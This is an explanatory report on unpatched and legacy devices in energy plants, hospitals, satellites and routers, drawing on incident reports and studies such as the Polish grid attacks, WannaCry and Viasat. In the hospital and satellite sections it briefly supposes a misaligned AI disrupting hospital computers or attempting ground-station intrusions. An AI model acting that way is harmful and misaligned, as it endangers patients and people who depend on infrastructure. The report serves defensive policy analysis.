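The attackers in Poland went further and damaged equipment. On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, they struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The investigators found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped heavily with that of the group known as Berserk Bear or Dragonfly, which the United States has linked to Russia's security service.

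At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged remote terminal units (RTUs), the devices a grid operator uses to monitor and control a distant substation. The grid operator lost contact with the sites, but the sites kept generating electricity. At the large heating plant, security software stopped the attackers' program from erasing data, and customers did not lose heat.

The attackers again got in through an exposed connection. At every affected substation, one device served as both firewall and remote-access gateway, and it accepted logins from the internet without a second form of identification. According to SecurityWeek, Hitachi Energy, which made some of the damaged equipment, told customers that the devices had default passwords, disabled security features and outdated firmware, and sat behind vulnerable firewalls. A manufacturer has an interest in blaming its customers, but the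 owners could have corrected most of these faults.

Insecure design did affect how much damage the attackers could do once inside. In its lessons from the incident, CISA warned that attackers can permanently damage OT devices that do not verify their firmware (Manufacturing Business Technology, *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*). Such a device will accept corrupted code and may never start again, and a replacement for an old model can be hard to find.

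On the same morning, attackers stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a second heating plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the plant's managers first assumed that one of them had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the others, and its analysis took more than three months. The operators restored the controllers from backups quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity.

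This plant's controllers were not on the public internet. The attackers had first broken into a wind farm, where a router connected the site to a private mobile network run by the electricity distribution company. The company required the wind farm to exchange control data with it over a serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a substation to reach the grid operator. But it had set no rules for the router's administrative connection, and any device on the private network could contact any other. From the wind farm, the attackers found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password, and used it to enter the plant's network. They spent a week exploring before causing any damage.

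CERT Polska believes this is the first real attack to use such a route. It found that the same misconfiguration was common in Poland and thinks it is widespread elsewhere.

Once inside, the attackers had little need for a software flaw. Netresec, which sells network monitoring, points out in *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring* that someone with that much access can shut down a plant with normal commands. The attackers stopped three Siemens controllers from different product ranges, including the current one, so buying newer equipment would not by itself have protected the plant. The wind farm's router no longer had its default password, and CERT Polska could not establish whether the attackers had obtained the new one or exploited a vulnerability. The known causes are a default password and a badly configured network, both fixable without replacing any old machinery.

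### The British power plant

Much less is public about the attack in Britain. The Sunday Telegraph reported in August 2026 that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a power plant for four days in July. The British government confirmed an incident at a small generator but said the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026) reports that the energy minister, Michael Shanks, called the generator "tiny" and said nobody lost power.

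The government has not publicly blamed Iran. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British incident and the attacks on American water systems. Nobody has published technical evidence that would let others check his judgement.

LevelBlue's *Energy Disruption in UK Critical Infrastructure and the Growing OT Cyber Threat* cites press reports that the site was a gas plant of about 15 megawatts, used at peak demand. The operator's name, the equipment involved and how the attackers got in have not been disclosed. The plant may have had an unpatchable controller, an unchanged password or neither, so the incident is not yet evidence that old equipment was to blame.

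## Why do hospitals keep medical devices that cannot be updated?

Hospitals buy machines that outlast the support for their software. An MRI scanner may run an ordinary version of Windows and still produce good images years after Microsoft stops supporting that version. Infusion pumps (which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate), patient monitors and heart implants also run software that sometimes needs fixing.

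*Principles and Practices for the Cybersecurity of Legacy Medical Devices* (2023), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), defines legacy devices as those that "cannot be reasonably protected against current cybersecurity threats", whatever their age. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that studied the problem for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), notes that some devices on sale today already meet this definition.

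### Cost, control and downtime

Medical devices are expensive, so hospitals replace them on a fixed schedule that gets the most use out of each one. MITRE found that this schedule often keeps devices in use after their makers stop supporting them. Replacing a device can also mean rebuilding a room, changing the network and retraining staff. A poor hospital may have to choose between using an insecure device and not offering the treatment.

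When a richer hospital replaces a device, it may sell the old one to a smaller hospital that is less able to protect it. This improves the richer hospital's security but doesn't reduce the number of vulnerable devices in use. Leasing could keep equipment newer, but it often costs more than buying, and the leasing company has little incentive to upgrade the hardware.

Hospitals also have limited control over the software. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found in its *Investigation* (2017) into the WannaCry attack that vendors generally managed equipment such as MRI scanners, local hospitals could not apply updates themselves, and vendor support was often poor. Hospitals may not be able to add their usual protections either. In Forescout data from 2025, 52% of connected medical devices ran Windows but only 10% of all such devices ran anti-malware software, probably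 because of software and certification restrictions, according to 24x7 Magazine.

Even when a patch is available, someone has to take the device out of use to install it. *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026) puts the average time to apply critical updates to hospital equipment at 491 days. That figure may be too high, since it comes from an announcement by a manufacturer that is developing a tool to schedule updates. It also measures delays for equipment that can be updated, so it doesn't cover unpatchable devices. Security teams are short of staff, and clinicians postpone updates that might disrupt their work. AI that writes patches faster would do little to shorten the delay for a scanner that has patients booked every day.

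### Does the FDA forbid patching?

Manufacturers "can always update a medical device for cybersecurity", according to an FDA fact sheet, and the agency does not typically need to review changes made solely for that purpose. Under FDA guidance from late 2016, manufacturers do not have to report such changes, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *How the FDA Pushes Medical Device Cybersecurity*. Many people still believe that regulatory clearance freezes a device's software, which the FDA lists among its "myths" about cybersecurity.

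The FDA also rejects the idea that hospitals can't patch devices. It says hospitals may need to patch them, but recommends working closely with the manufacturer because any change requires a risk assessment.

The myth that FDA rules prevent patching probably survives because regulation does make patching more expensive. A manufacturer has to validate every software change to show that the device still works as it should. The FDA always permits patches, but that permission does not oblige a manufacturer to write one after support ends.

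### How many devices have known flaws?

MITRE found no valid data on how many legacy devices American hospitals use. The largest samples come from Claroty and Forescout, which sell products for finding and protecting such devices. They can only count devices on networks they monitor.

Claroty (2025) examined more than 2.25 million connected medical devices in 351 healthcare organisations. In 99% of the organisations, at least one device had a flaw that attackers are known to have exploited somewhere. This figure overstates the problem, because a hospital with thousands of devices counts even if only one is affected. About 9% of all the devices were affected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine in Ten Healthcare Organizations Use the Most Vulnerable IoT Devices*. Among imaging devices, such as X-ray machines and scanners, the share was 28%.

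Claroty's 2023 report put the figure for medical devices at 23%, according to 24x7 Magazine. The drop to 9% could mean that hospitals patched their equipment or that Claroty counted a different mix of devices. Neither figure distinguishes flaws that hospitals could patch from those they could not.

The number of machines running unsupported operating systems can jump without any change to the machines themselves. Fortune (2020) reported that 83% of internet-connected imaging devices in the United States were vulnerable, up from 56% in 2018. Palo Alto Networks, the security company that produced the figures, attributed the increase to the end of support for Windows 7.

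The same thing happened when support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025. Forescout's *The Riskiest Connected Devices in 2026* (2026), based on data from one week in February, reports a 35% share for legacy Windows in healthcare. This is probably a share of Windows machines, not of all devices, since at least 64% of healthcare devices in the same data run other operating systems. The 35% figure includes office computers, and Forescout could not tell which Windows 10 machines still receive extended security updates. According to an older Claroty figure quoted by HealSecurity, 14% of devices ran unsupported operating systems.

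RunSafe, a security vendor, surveyed 551 healthcare professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany, according to Embedded Computing Design's *RunSafe Security Releases 2026 Medical Device Cybersecurity Index* (2026). It found that 28% of their organisations used devices past the end of support and 44% used devices with known, unpatched flaws. These are shares of organisations, not of devices, and some respondents may not have known what their hospital owned.

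Most hospital devices are not directly on the internet. Coker (2026), in *Critical Medical Devices Unable to Support PQC Transition*, reports that Forescout studied more than 2.5 million devices in over 50 healthcare organisations and found about 5,500 systems exposed to the internet, or roughly 0.2% of the sample. To reach the others, an attacker would normally have to enter the hospital's network first.

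The same study found that only 6% of connected medical devices had remote-login software that could move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, compared with 50% of ordinary IT devices. This mainly threatens the secrecy of patient records, but it also suggests that few medical devices can adopt new security standards.

### Which devices matter most to patients?

Forescout ranks medication dispensing systems as the riskiest type of medical device, followed by medical image printers, gateways that pass scans between systems, MRI scanners and healthcare workstations. Its score combines a device's flaws and settings, its importance to the organisation and its exposure to the internet, so it is a poor guide to physical danger. Infusion pumps are not in the top five, although a pump that gives the wrong dose could injure someone much faster than a faulty printer.

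Pumps and pacemakers matter most because they act directly on the body. A false reading on a patient monitor could lead staff to give the wrong treatment or miss an emergency, and monitors and similar bedside devices are the largest group in Claroty's data. A scanner that stops working mainly causes delay, which can still be dangerous if a patient with a suspected stroke has to go to another hospital.

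Workstations average 18 flaws each in Forescout's data, but staff can often move to another machine, so workstations matter more as a way into the network. Some building equipment belongs higher on the list than its name suggests, since hospitals use it to run lifts and keep medicines cold.

### WannaCry in English hospitals

On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began locking computers in at least 100 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospital and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS), though it was not aimed at hospitals. It locked 34 of those trusts out of devices, and many of the rest shut down their own systems as a precaution.

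The National Audit Office reports that WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, 1% of all such equipment in the NHS. The figure excludes devices that staff disconnected to protect them. Some hospitals could not send MRI results to the doctors treating the patients, even when the scanner worked.

Unpatchable equipment was only a small part of the problem. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier. Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, accounted for a minority of infections, though it still ran on about 5% of NHS computers and medical equipment, including some MRI scanners. Better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected the infected organisations whether or not they had patched.

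Microsoft released a patch for Windows XP immediately after the attack. It could have done so earlier but had decided not to for business reasons. Hospitals still depended on vendors to install the patch on their scanners.

### An update for 465,000 pacemakers

In August 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States because hackers could have reprogrammed them. Patients kept their implants despite the recall. A clinic could fix the flaw in about three minutes by installing new firmware, Fortune (2017) reported. During the update the pacemaker ran in a backup mode that paced the heart at 67 beats per minute, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

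The update carried a small risk of its own. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* gives the failure rates from the manufacturer's earlier updates:

| Malfunction | Rate | Expected cases in 465,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, old firmware reloaded | 0.161% | about 750 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | about 14 |

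The last column is calculated as if every patient had the update and the old rates still applied. Fourteen failed pacemakers would be a serious harm to accept in order to prevent an attack that nobody had yet seen. Doctors could reduce the danger by recording the settings beforehand and, for patients who depended on constant pacing, by updating where a temporary pacemaker was available (Fornell, 2017). The FDA and Abbott advised against surgery to replace the devices.

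Whether to install such an update depends on how likely an attack is. If AI makes attacks on implants easier, the three-minute update becomes more worthwhile, but each patient still has to visit a clinic to get it. Abbott extended the firmware upgrade to 11 families of implanted defibrillators in April 2018 (Mulero, 2018, *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*).

### The Contec patient monitors

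On 30 January 2025 the FDA and CISA warned about the Contec CMS8000, a patient monitor that had been on the market since about 2005, according to Englert. An unauthorised user could take control of the monitor, and it sent patient data outside the hospital once it was online. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) adds that an attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a network at once. Another company sold the same monitor as the Epsimed MN-120, so some owners may not have recognised it by the name Contec.

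The agencies called one of the flaws a backdoor, meaning a hidden way in. Claroty disagreed, because the manufacturer had openly instructed hospitals in the manual to use that network address. It judged the flaw to be insecure design rather than a deliberate campaign to collect data. Whatever the manufacturer's motives, the monitor was unsafe on a network.

Before a patch existed, the FDA told hospitals to disconnect the monitors from their networks and to stop using any that they relied on for remote monitoring. Contec's patch, announced in July 2025, removed the networking functions altogether, so staff can read vital signs from a patched monitor only at the bedside. The patch makes the monitors secure, but a hospital that bought them so that one nurse could watch several rooms can no longer use them for that.

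### Has a hacked device hurt anyone?

No publicly known injury or death has been traced to a hacked medical device. The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths linked to the Contec flaws. There were no known reports of harm from the pacemaker flaws either, according to ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*.

This record is reassuring but incomplete, because a doctor whose patient receives the wrong dose has many likelier explanations than hacking. Managers at the Polish heating plant similarly blamed a contractor at first. Business Wire reports that 24% of organisations in RunSafe's survey had experienced attacks or exploited flaws involving medical devices, and that 80% of the incidents caused moderate or significant disruption to patient care. Disruption does not necessarily mean injury, and the survey did not investigate individual cases.

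The evidence of danger is stronger for ransomware that disables a whole hospital. WannaCry forced hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,494 appointments, including operations, and at least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The National Audit Office found no reported cases of harm, but it relied on hospitals to report them, and the effects of a delayed cancer diagnosis might not appear for months.

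A misaligned AI that wanted to disrupt medical care would not need to master how an infusion pump works. Locking the computers staff use for records and test results has already disrupted hospitals on a much larger scale.

### Who is responsible after support ends?

IMDRF divides a device's life into development, support, limited support and end of support. Limited support gives the hospital time to prepare a replacement. At end of support, responsibility for security passes mainly to the hospital, though national rules may still require the manufacturer to do some work. IMDRF wants manufacturers to announce the dates of these stages as early as possible, even at purchase, so hospitals can plan to retire the device or protect it in other ways.

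This arrangement is clear, but it makes the organisation with the least control over the software responsible for the device when it is hardest to protect. It works best for a large hospital with its own security team. The guidance also leaves out resellers, even though resale is one way old devices reach hospitals that cannot protect them.

MITRE tried to make the scheme practical for smaller hospitals. Its eight recommendations include standard agreements for sharing information, training, and mutual aid between hospitals. The first is a pilot project to collect data on legacy devices, which could show whether paying hospitals to replace them would be worthwhile. Neither MITRE's recommendations nor IMDRF's guidance is binding.

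Progress since then has mostly concerned new equipment. US law now sets security requirements for new devices, and a later MITRE paper by Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues (2026) is about designing devices that use emerging technologies. For legacy devices, the FDA had asked for comments on a proposal for manufacturers to hand over responsibility through a formal agreement, but it had taken no further action by November 2023, according to AgencyIQ's *Key takeaways from FDA's contracted report on legacy medical device cybersecurity*.

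Buyers have become stricter too. In RunSafe's 2026 survey, 56% of organisations had rejected a device over security concerns, up from 46% a year earlier. The US government is funding research into better patching for equipment already in hospitals, with $6.9 million going to the first phase of the Siemens Healthineers project. This research could shorten the 491-day wait for updates, but not for devices whose makers have stopped writing updates.

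## How exposed are satellites already in orbit?

Satellites connect remote towns to the telephone network, carry data from pipelines and wind farms, and broadcast navigation signals. *SatBleed* (Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12,149 satellites were active in April 2025. Their owners can almost never send a technician to replace a faulty part.

A satellite is only one part of a space system. A wind farm far from any cable might have a satellite modem, which is a type of user terminal. The modem exchanges radio signals with a satellite, which relays them to a ground station connected to the rest of the network. Operators also use ground stations to send commands to the satellite and receive reports on its condition. Each part offers a different way to fix a flaw:

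| Part | What it does | How its owner can fix a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Relays signals or collects data | Send new software by radio, if the design allows it |
| Ground station and control network | Commands the satellite and connects it to other networks | Patch or replace equipment on Earth |
| Radio link | Carries commands, reports and customers' data | Turn on encryption, if the equipment at both ends supports it |
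| User terminal | Connects the customer | Send an update over the link, or replace the terminal |

### Can anyone patch a satellite?

Many spacecraft, including some in orbit, can receive new software after launch. The two Voyager probes left Earth in 1977, and in 2023 NASA sent them a patch to prevent a repeat of a glitch that had affected Voyager 1 the year before. The signal took more than 18 hours to arrive, according to Popular Science's *Voyager probes get virtual tune-up to keep decades-long missions going and going*. Because the patch could have accidentally overwritten essential code, it went first to Voyager 2, whose data engineers considered less valuable.

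Satellites near Earth have much shorter signal delays but little contact time. One in low Earth orbit typically passes over a ground station several times a day, for a few minutes each time. Uploading new firmware to ESTCube-1, a small Estonian satellite, generally took several days to a week, according to its team. Radios on such satellites may send only 9,600 bits per second, so a perfect ten-minute pass would carry just 720 kilobytes.

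The greater obstacle to patching is the risk of losing the satellite. A faulty patch to its radio can cut the only link through which the operator could correct the mistake. Without commands from the ground, the satellite may overheat or point the wrong way. Planta and colleagues report that this risk is why operators rarely patch hardware in space. If an operator considers every update too dangerous, the radio is unpatchable in practice even though it can accept new firmware.

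Some protections are also hard to add after launch. Flying Laptop, a German research satellite launched in 2017, encrypts its commands but does not authenticate them, and its developers planned authentication only for its successor. Old or small processors may have little computing power to spare, and extra security checks use electricity and create new ways for the satellite to fail. *The Satellite Encryption Gap*, from the US think tank CSIS, argues that designers need to build in security before launch.

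Small satellites in low orbit usually have short missions, so their flaws can gradually disappear as operators replace them. Larger communications satellites stay in use longer. KA-SAT, which provides broadband in Europe, began commercial service in 2011 and was still operating when attackers disrupted its network in 2022.

### Flaws in satellite software

For decades, satellite makers relied partly on keeping their software secret. In 2023 Willbold and colleagues published an analysis of firmware from three satellites. They had obtained the firmware after long negotiations with the developers. The satellites were Flying Laptop, the European Space Agency's research satellite OPS-SAT, and ESTCube-1, which had been out of service since 2015.

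The team found 13 vulnerabilities. ESTCube-1 and OPS-SAT did not properly check who was sending commands, so an outsider with a suitable ground station could have controlled them. OPS-SAT's software included encryption and authentication for one of its radios, but the developers had switched them off. In ground tests, the team ran its own code on two of the three systems, which would have given an attacker full control.

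They also surveyed 19 satellite professionals about 17 satellites. Nine had some protection against outsiders taking control, three had none, and for the other five the respondents did not know or would not say. Five respondents counted an obscure protocol as protection, and five used encryption. One respondent wrote, "We focused on providing a functioning system instead of a secure one."

Willbold and colleagues concluded that most small satellites in low orbit, outside the large constellations, have no protection against malicious commands. Their sample is too small to establish this, and people who agree to answer questions about security may not be typical. The study is stronger evidence that working satellites had serious flaws, including ones built with help from a major space agency.

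Later research has moved from individual satellites to parts that many of them share. Planta and colleagues examined radio modules from three suppliers whose products have flown on more than a hundred missions. The most serious vulnerability they found, which they call SatBleed, lets an attacker who imitates a satellite obtain the secret key that a ground station uses to sign its commands. With the key, the attacker could send genuine-looking commands to the satellite.

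The researchers studied public recordings of signals from 64 active missions that appeared to use the affected module, and judged 28 of them plausibly vulnerable. They did not test the vulnerability on satellites in orbit. They call 28 a lower bound because they left out missions whose signals they could not interpret. But the estimate assumes that the missions use standard firmware and ground equipment from the same supplier, so it could be too high if many operators have made changes.

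SatBleed leaks the key from a radio on Earth, which an operator can update or replace without endangering the satellite. An operator who suspected a leak would still have to change the key. Removing an intruder who had already altered the satellite's software could be much harder. Two of the three modules do not check their software for tampering when they start, and none has a reliable way to return to a trusted version. Unlike a pump controller's owner, a satellite's owner cannot repair the device by hand and has to work through a radio that the intruder may control.

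An intruder might also be able to spread from one component to the rest of the spacecraft. In *Trust Without Boundaries*, Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues (2026) studied NASA's core Flight System, open-source software that more than 40 of the agency's missions have used. Its applications share one area of memory, and any of them can restart another or change the spacecraft's clock. In five experiments on a NASA simulator, the researchers showed that a malicious application could affect the whole system using only the access every application normally has. They assumed the attacker had already placed code on board, for example through a malicious update, and did not test how difficult that would be.

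AI has already found at least one serious flaw in space software. In 2025 the security company AISLE used its AI system to examine CryptoLib, which protects communications between spacecraft and the ground. The system found a flaw in the authentication code that had gone unnoticed for three years, and AISLE helped release a fix in four days, according to the company's *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)*. AISLE sells this kind of analysis and described the threat in dramatic terms, but Primetimer notes that an attacker would first have needed an operator's credentials.

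The four days cover fixing the library's code, not installing the fix on any spacecraft. AI may therefore shorten the step that was already fairly quick, while operators still have to test the new software and decide whether to risk uploading it.

### Unencrypted links

A satellite can work properly and still broadcast its customers' data to anyone with a dish. In *Don't Look Up*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator. Over seven months, they listened to 39 of these satellites from a roof in San Diego, using about $600 of consumer equipment. The satellites carried 411 transponders, which relay signals back to Earth.

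Half of the links carried unencrypted internet traffic. In nine hours the researchers saw the phone numbers of 2,711 T-Mobile users, and they could read text messages and listen to calls. Other links exposed the locations of Mexican military equipment and login details for Walmart's inventory system in Mexico. Power companies and oil and gas pipelines used satellite links to supervise remote equipment.

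The 50% figure is not the share of messages that were readable, because people's own devices had encrypted nearly all of their web browsing before it reached the satellite. The researchers received only signals sent down to North America in one frequency band, and they did not study networks in low orbit such as Starlink. They never transmitted anything, so their results show what an attacker could learn but not whether an attacker could send commands to a pipeline.

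Most of these links could be patched but had not been. Nearly all the popular types of terminal support encryption, but their owners had not always turned it on. Encryption uses some of the link's limited capacity, can need more power than a remote site has, may require an extra licence fee, and makes faults harder to diagnose. According to the team's summary, *Eavesdropping on Internal Networks via Unencrypted Satellites* (2025), the researchers warned the companies and then confirmed fixes at T-Mobile, Walmart and KPU, an Alaskan telecoms company. None of these fixes required a new satellite.

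### The attack on Viasat

The best-known attack on a satellite service did not damage the satellite. On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the KA-SAT satellite. According to the *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) by Viasat, the satellite's owner, the attackers entered the network through a misconfigured remote-access gateway on the ground. They then sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data that the modems needed to connect.

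The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports a later, higher estimate of 40,000 to 45,000 modems knocked offline. A separate flood of requests had made it harder for customers to reconnect. Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, said in 2023 that the company still did not know how the attackers got into the gateway, but that they had not used a previously unknown flaw or a default password. He thought better basic security would probably have prevented the less sophisticated part of the attack. The United States and European governments blamed Russia.

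A factory reset could restore the modems, but Viasat found it quicker to send many customers new ones. It had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March, so the repair meant replacing equipment at thousands of separate sites.

Enercon, a German maker of wind turbines, was one of the unintended victims. It lost remote monitoring of 5,800 turbines in central Europe, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating electricity, and grid operators could still control their output. Many of the wind farms had no backup connection, so Enercon replaced modems or switched sites to mobile networks. It had reconnected more than 95% of the turbines by 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack, according to a company statement republished by Evwind as *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption*.

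The ground segment has been the weak point in practice because attackers can reach it over ordinary networks, and one management system may control thousands of terminals. In one attack, the intruders got in through ordinary network equipment, a type of device with many flaws of its own. A misaligned AI could attempt the same kind of intrusion from a data centre. To command a satellite directly, it would also need a transmitter, which is easier to get than it used to be. Willbold and colleagues put the price of a basic ground station at less than $10,000 and noted that cloud companies rent them out, though a rental company could still refuse a customer who had no right to contact the satellite.

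The public record may overstate how much more often attacks hit ground equipment than satellites, because investigators can take apart a broken modem but not a broken satellite in orbit. An operator might also mistake an attack on a satellite for radiation damage or an ordinary fault.

### Rules for new satellites

The European Commission's June 2025 proposal for an EU Space Act, which is not yet law, included separate cybersecurity requirements for the space industry. A March 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU would instead bring the industry more fully under existing European cybersecurity law, according to the law firm E+H's *EU Space Act vs NIS2*. The European Parliament's industry committee also favoured that approach when it backed the plan in November, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026).

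The United States has no single space regulator and has relied heavily on guidance. A month after the Viasat attack, US agencies urged satellite communication companies and their customers to adopt new protections, The Record reports. Guidance can reach existing networks quickly, but a company may decide that the protections cost too much.

Design rules can ensure that new satellites authenticate commands and recover safely from a failed update, but they do much less for satellites already in orbit, whose owners have to rely mainly on security measures on the ground. Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Probes Space Threat Landscape in New Report* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommends encryption, regular patching and segmentation. Segmentation, which means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest, is especially relevant to the Viasat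 attack because the intruders moved from the gateway to the system that managed the modems.

### What would people lose?

ENISA rated the space sector highly critical for the first time in 2026, placing it alongside electricity and banking, according to Inside Privacy. It rated drinking water only moderately critical. The space sector's rating reflects how many other services now rely on satellites, but the effect of a failure depends on which satellites fail and what backups their customers have.

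Satellite communications are easiest to replace where there are cables or mobile networks. Power Technology reports that Germany's national cybersecurity agency expected the loss of Enercon's monitoring to have no effect on grid stability, because network operators had other ways to communicate. A remote town or a ship may have no such alternative. Sometimes the satellite is the backup, as at KPU, where the unencrypted link came into use only when the main connection failed. An attack on both satellites and ground networks could therefore do more harm than separate attacks on each.

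Navigation satellites such as GPS also broadcast precise time, which mobile networks, power grids and financial exchanges use to synchronise their equipment. A good local clock can cover a short interruption, but it gradually drifts. Aircraft and ships can navigate with other instruments, but these are less convenient and often less accurate. The studies of small research satellites and commercial links do not show how easily an attacker could disrupt navigation satellites, which have different designs and operators.

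The loss of one small research satellite would matter mainly to its owner. Willbold and colleagues warn that attackers could do much more harm by using a satellite's thrusters to cause a collision, because the debris could hit other satellites and start a chain reaction. Planta and colleagues suggest that malicious software could also spread by radio between satellites with the same module. Nobody is publicly known to have done either, and many small satellites have no thrusters.

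## How long do flaws last in routers, vehicles and other embedded devices?

An embedded device is a small computer built into a larger product, such as a router, a camera, a car or a locomotive. Unlike satellite owners, the owners of these products can usually get physical access to them. Many devices still keep their flaws for a decade or more, because repairs require cooperation between the owner, the company that brands the product and the companies that wrote its software.

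### Who can repair a router?

A home router's processor comes from a chip maker, which sells it with a software kit. The kit contains drivers for the chip's radio and other hardware, and a version of the Linux kernel, which is the core of a free operating system. A contract manufacturer turns the kit into firmware, often adding components from other suppliers. A company such as D-Link or Netgear then sells the router under its own name.

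Linux developers may fix a kernel flaw within days of its discovery, but the fix reaches a device only after the chip maker adds it to its software kit, the manufacturer rebuilds the firmware, the brand releases it and the owner installs it. The brand may be unable to switch to a newer kernel by itself, because the drivers belong to the chip maker and may only work with the old one. The engineers who built the device may also no longer be available to help. Schneier's *Router Security* describes engineering teams that come together to build a router and then disperse.

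In *Anchors that Don't Lift* (2026), Badola, Ghosh and colleagues traced this chain for 306 routers and cameras from five brands. Five chip makers supplied 94.7% of the chip models the researchers identified, so one outdated kit can affect many products. Of the 40 kits whose kernels they could date, 11 used a kernel that Linux developers had stopped supporting by the year the chip came out. One Broadcom chip from 2015 came with a kernel whose support had ended in 2011, and a router containing the chip went on sale in 2016.

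Manufacturers rarely updated the kernel that chip makers had chosen. In the 174 cases where the researchers could compare versions, only 12 products shipped with a newer kernel than the one in the kit's source code.

The obstacle to using newer kernels is mostly economic. One of Qualcomm's kits has a recent kernel and is based on OpenWrt, router software that volunteers maintain. Owners can sometimes install OpenWrt themselves, but Badola and colleagues could match only 100 of their 306 devices to a release, and OpenWrt had recently dropped support for 26 of those 100. Volunteers often can't support a device because its drivers are proprietary. Regulation doesn't solve this either, since a product can meet the two most influential security standards for such devices with a kernel that is already out of support.

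### Old software and inflated counts

An old kernel doesn't contain every flaw listed for its version number, because manufacturers remove the parts a router doesn't need. A flaw in a graphics driver, for example, is harmless if the driver isn't there. Badola and colleagues counted 4,249 different flaws across D-Link's products when they matched version numbers to public lists, as earlier studies had done, but only 43 when they searched the source code for the flaws themselves. Searching the code reduced the count across the five brands by about 99.8%.

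The lower count is probably an undercount, because the search tool only detects flaws for which someone has written a pattern. But the gap between the two counts is so large that any figure based on version numbers needs caution. Forescout's average of 161 known vulnerabilities per firmware image, for example, may have the same problem, and it comes from just five images, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

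BusyBox, a bundle of basic utilities, is in so much firmware that one flaw can affect many makers' products. According to *EvoPatch-IoT* (2026), which tests a method for finding known BusyBox flaws and judging whether the maker has patched them, makers often leave out reliable version labels or apply only part of a fix. A security team that hears about a BusyBox flaw may therefore be unable to tell whether its cameras are affected.

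### URGENT/11, from disclosure to repair

In July 2019 Armis, which sells device monitoring, disclosed 11 flaws known together as URGENT/11. They were in networking software used by VxWorks, an operating system found in industrial controllers and medical equipment. Interpeak had written the software and licensed it to several operating-system makers before the maker of VxWorks bought the company in 2006, so equipment that had never run VxWorks could have the same flaws.

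Armis showed that it could take over two common programmable logic controllers, one from Rockwell and one from Schneider Electric, without a password. Both companies issued patches. About 17 months after the disclosure, Armis' *Unpatched, Unprepared, Unprotected* (2020) reported that 97% of the affected operational technology devices were still unpatched. SecurityWeek's *Vast Majority of OT Devices Affected by Urgent/11 Vulnerabilities Still Unpatched* (2020) put the patched share at 2.38% for Rockwell devices and under 1% for Schneider's.

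Armis gives no sample size, and it profits when customers decide that patching has failed. The figures are also six years old, and owners have probably updated or replaced some of the equipment since. Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion that few owners had installed the patches.

Most of these devices could have been patched but weren't. The slowest step seems to have been the last one, installation by the owner. For example, Cisco released patches for a set of flaws in its equipment on the day they were disclosed in 2020, but Armis found 80% of the affected devices still unpatched that December. Some makers of medical devices, however, never issued an update for URGENT/11. A supplier had written a fix, but the device makers' customers had no contract with that supplier and no way to install it.

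Fixes can be slow to reach devices even when one company controls most of the update process. Google makes Pixel phones and maintains the version of the Linux kernel that Android uses. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked several kernel flaws and found that the fixes took 153 to 192 days to reach Pixel firmware after Google had added them to the right kernel versions. In the meantime, Google shipped four or five firmware releases without them.

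Telling owners about outdated devices can help. A Japanese service that checks home networks found 42 device models still in use past the end of support, all first sold between 2007 and 2016. *Am I Infected?* (2025) reports that a high share of the owners who learned of the problem dealt with it. However, people who ask for a security check are probably more willing to act than most.

### After support ends

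Researchers at Arizona State University and the CISPA research centre in Germany ran 54 published exploits against emulated copies of 3,569 firmware versions from 566 models of old routers and cameras (Tay, Nath and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street*). At least one exploit worked on 312 of the models. In 181 models, the latest firmware still had a flaw that the maker had never disclosed for that model, and an internet scan found about 1.04 million of these devices online.

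About 1.88 million of the vulnerable devices online were past the end of support, while 60,800 were still supported. The true numbers are likely to be higher, since a scan can't detect most devices inside a home network. But when the team rechecked 60 of the method's findings by hand, 13 were wrong, although nine of those were different, previously unknown flaws.

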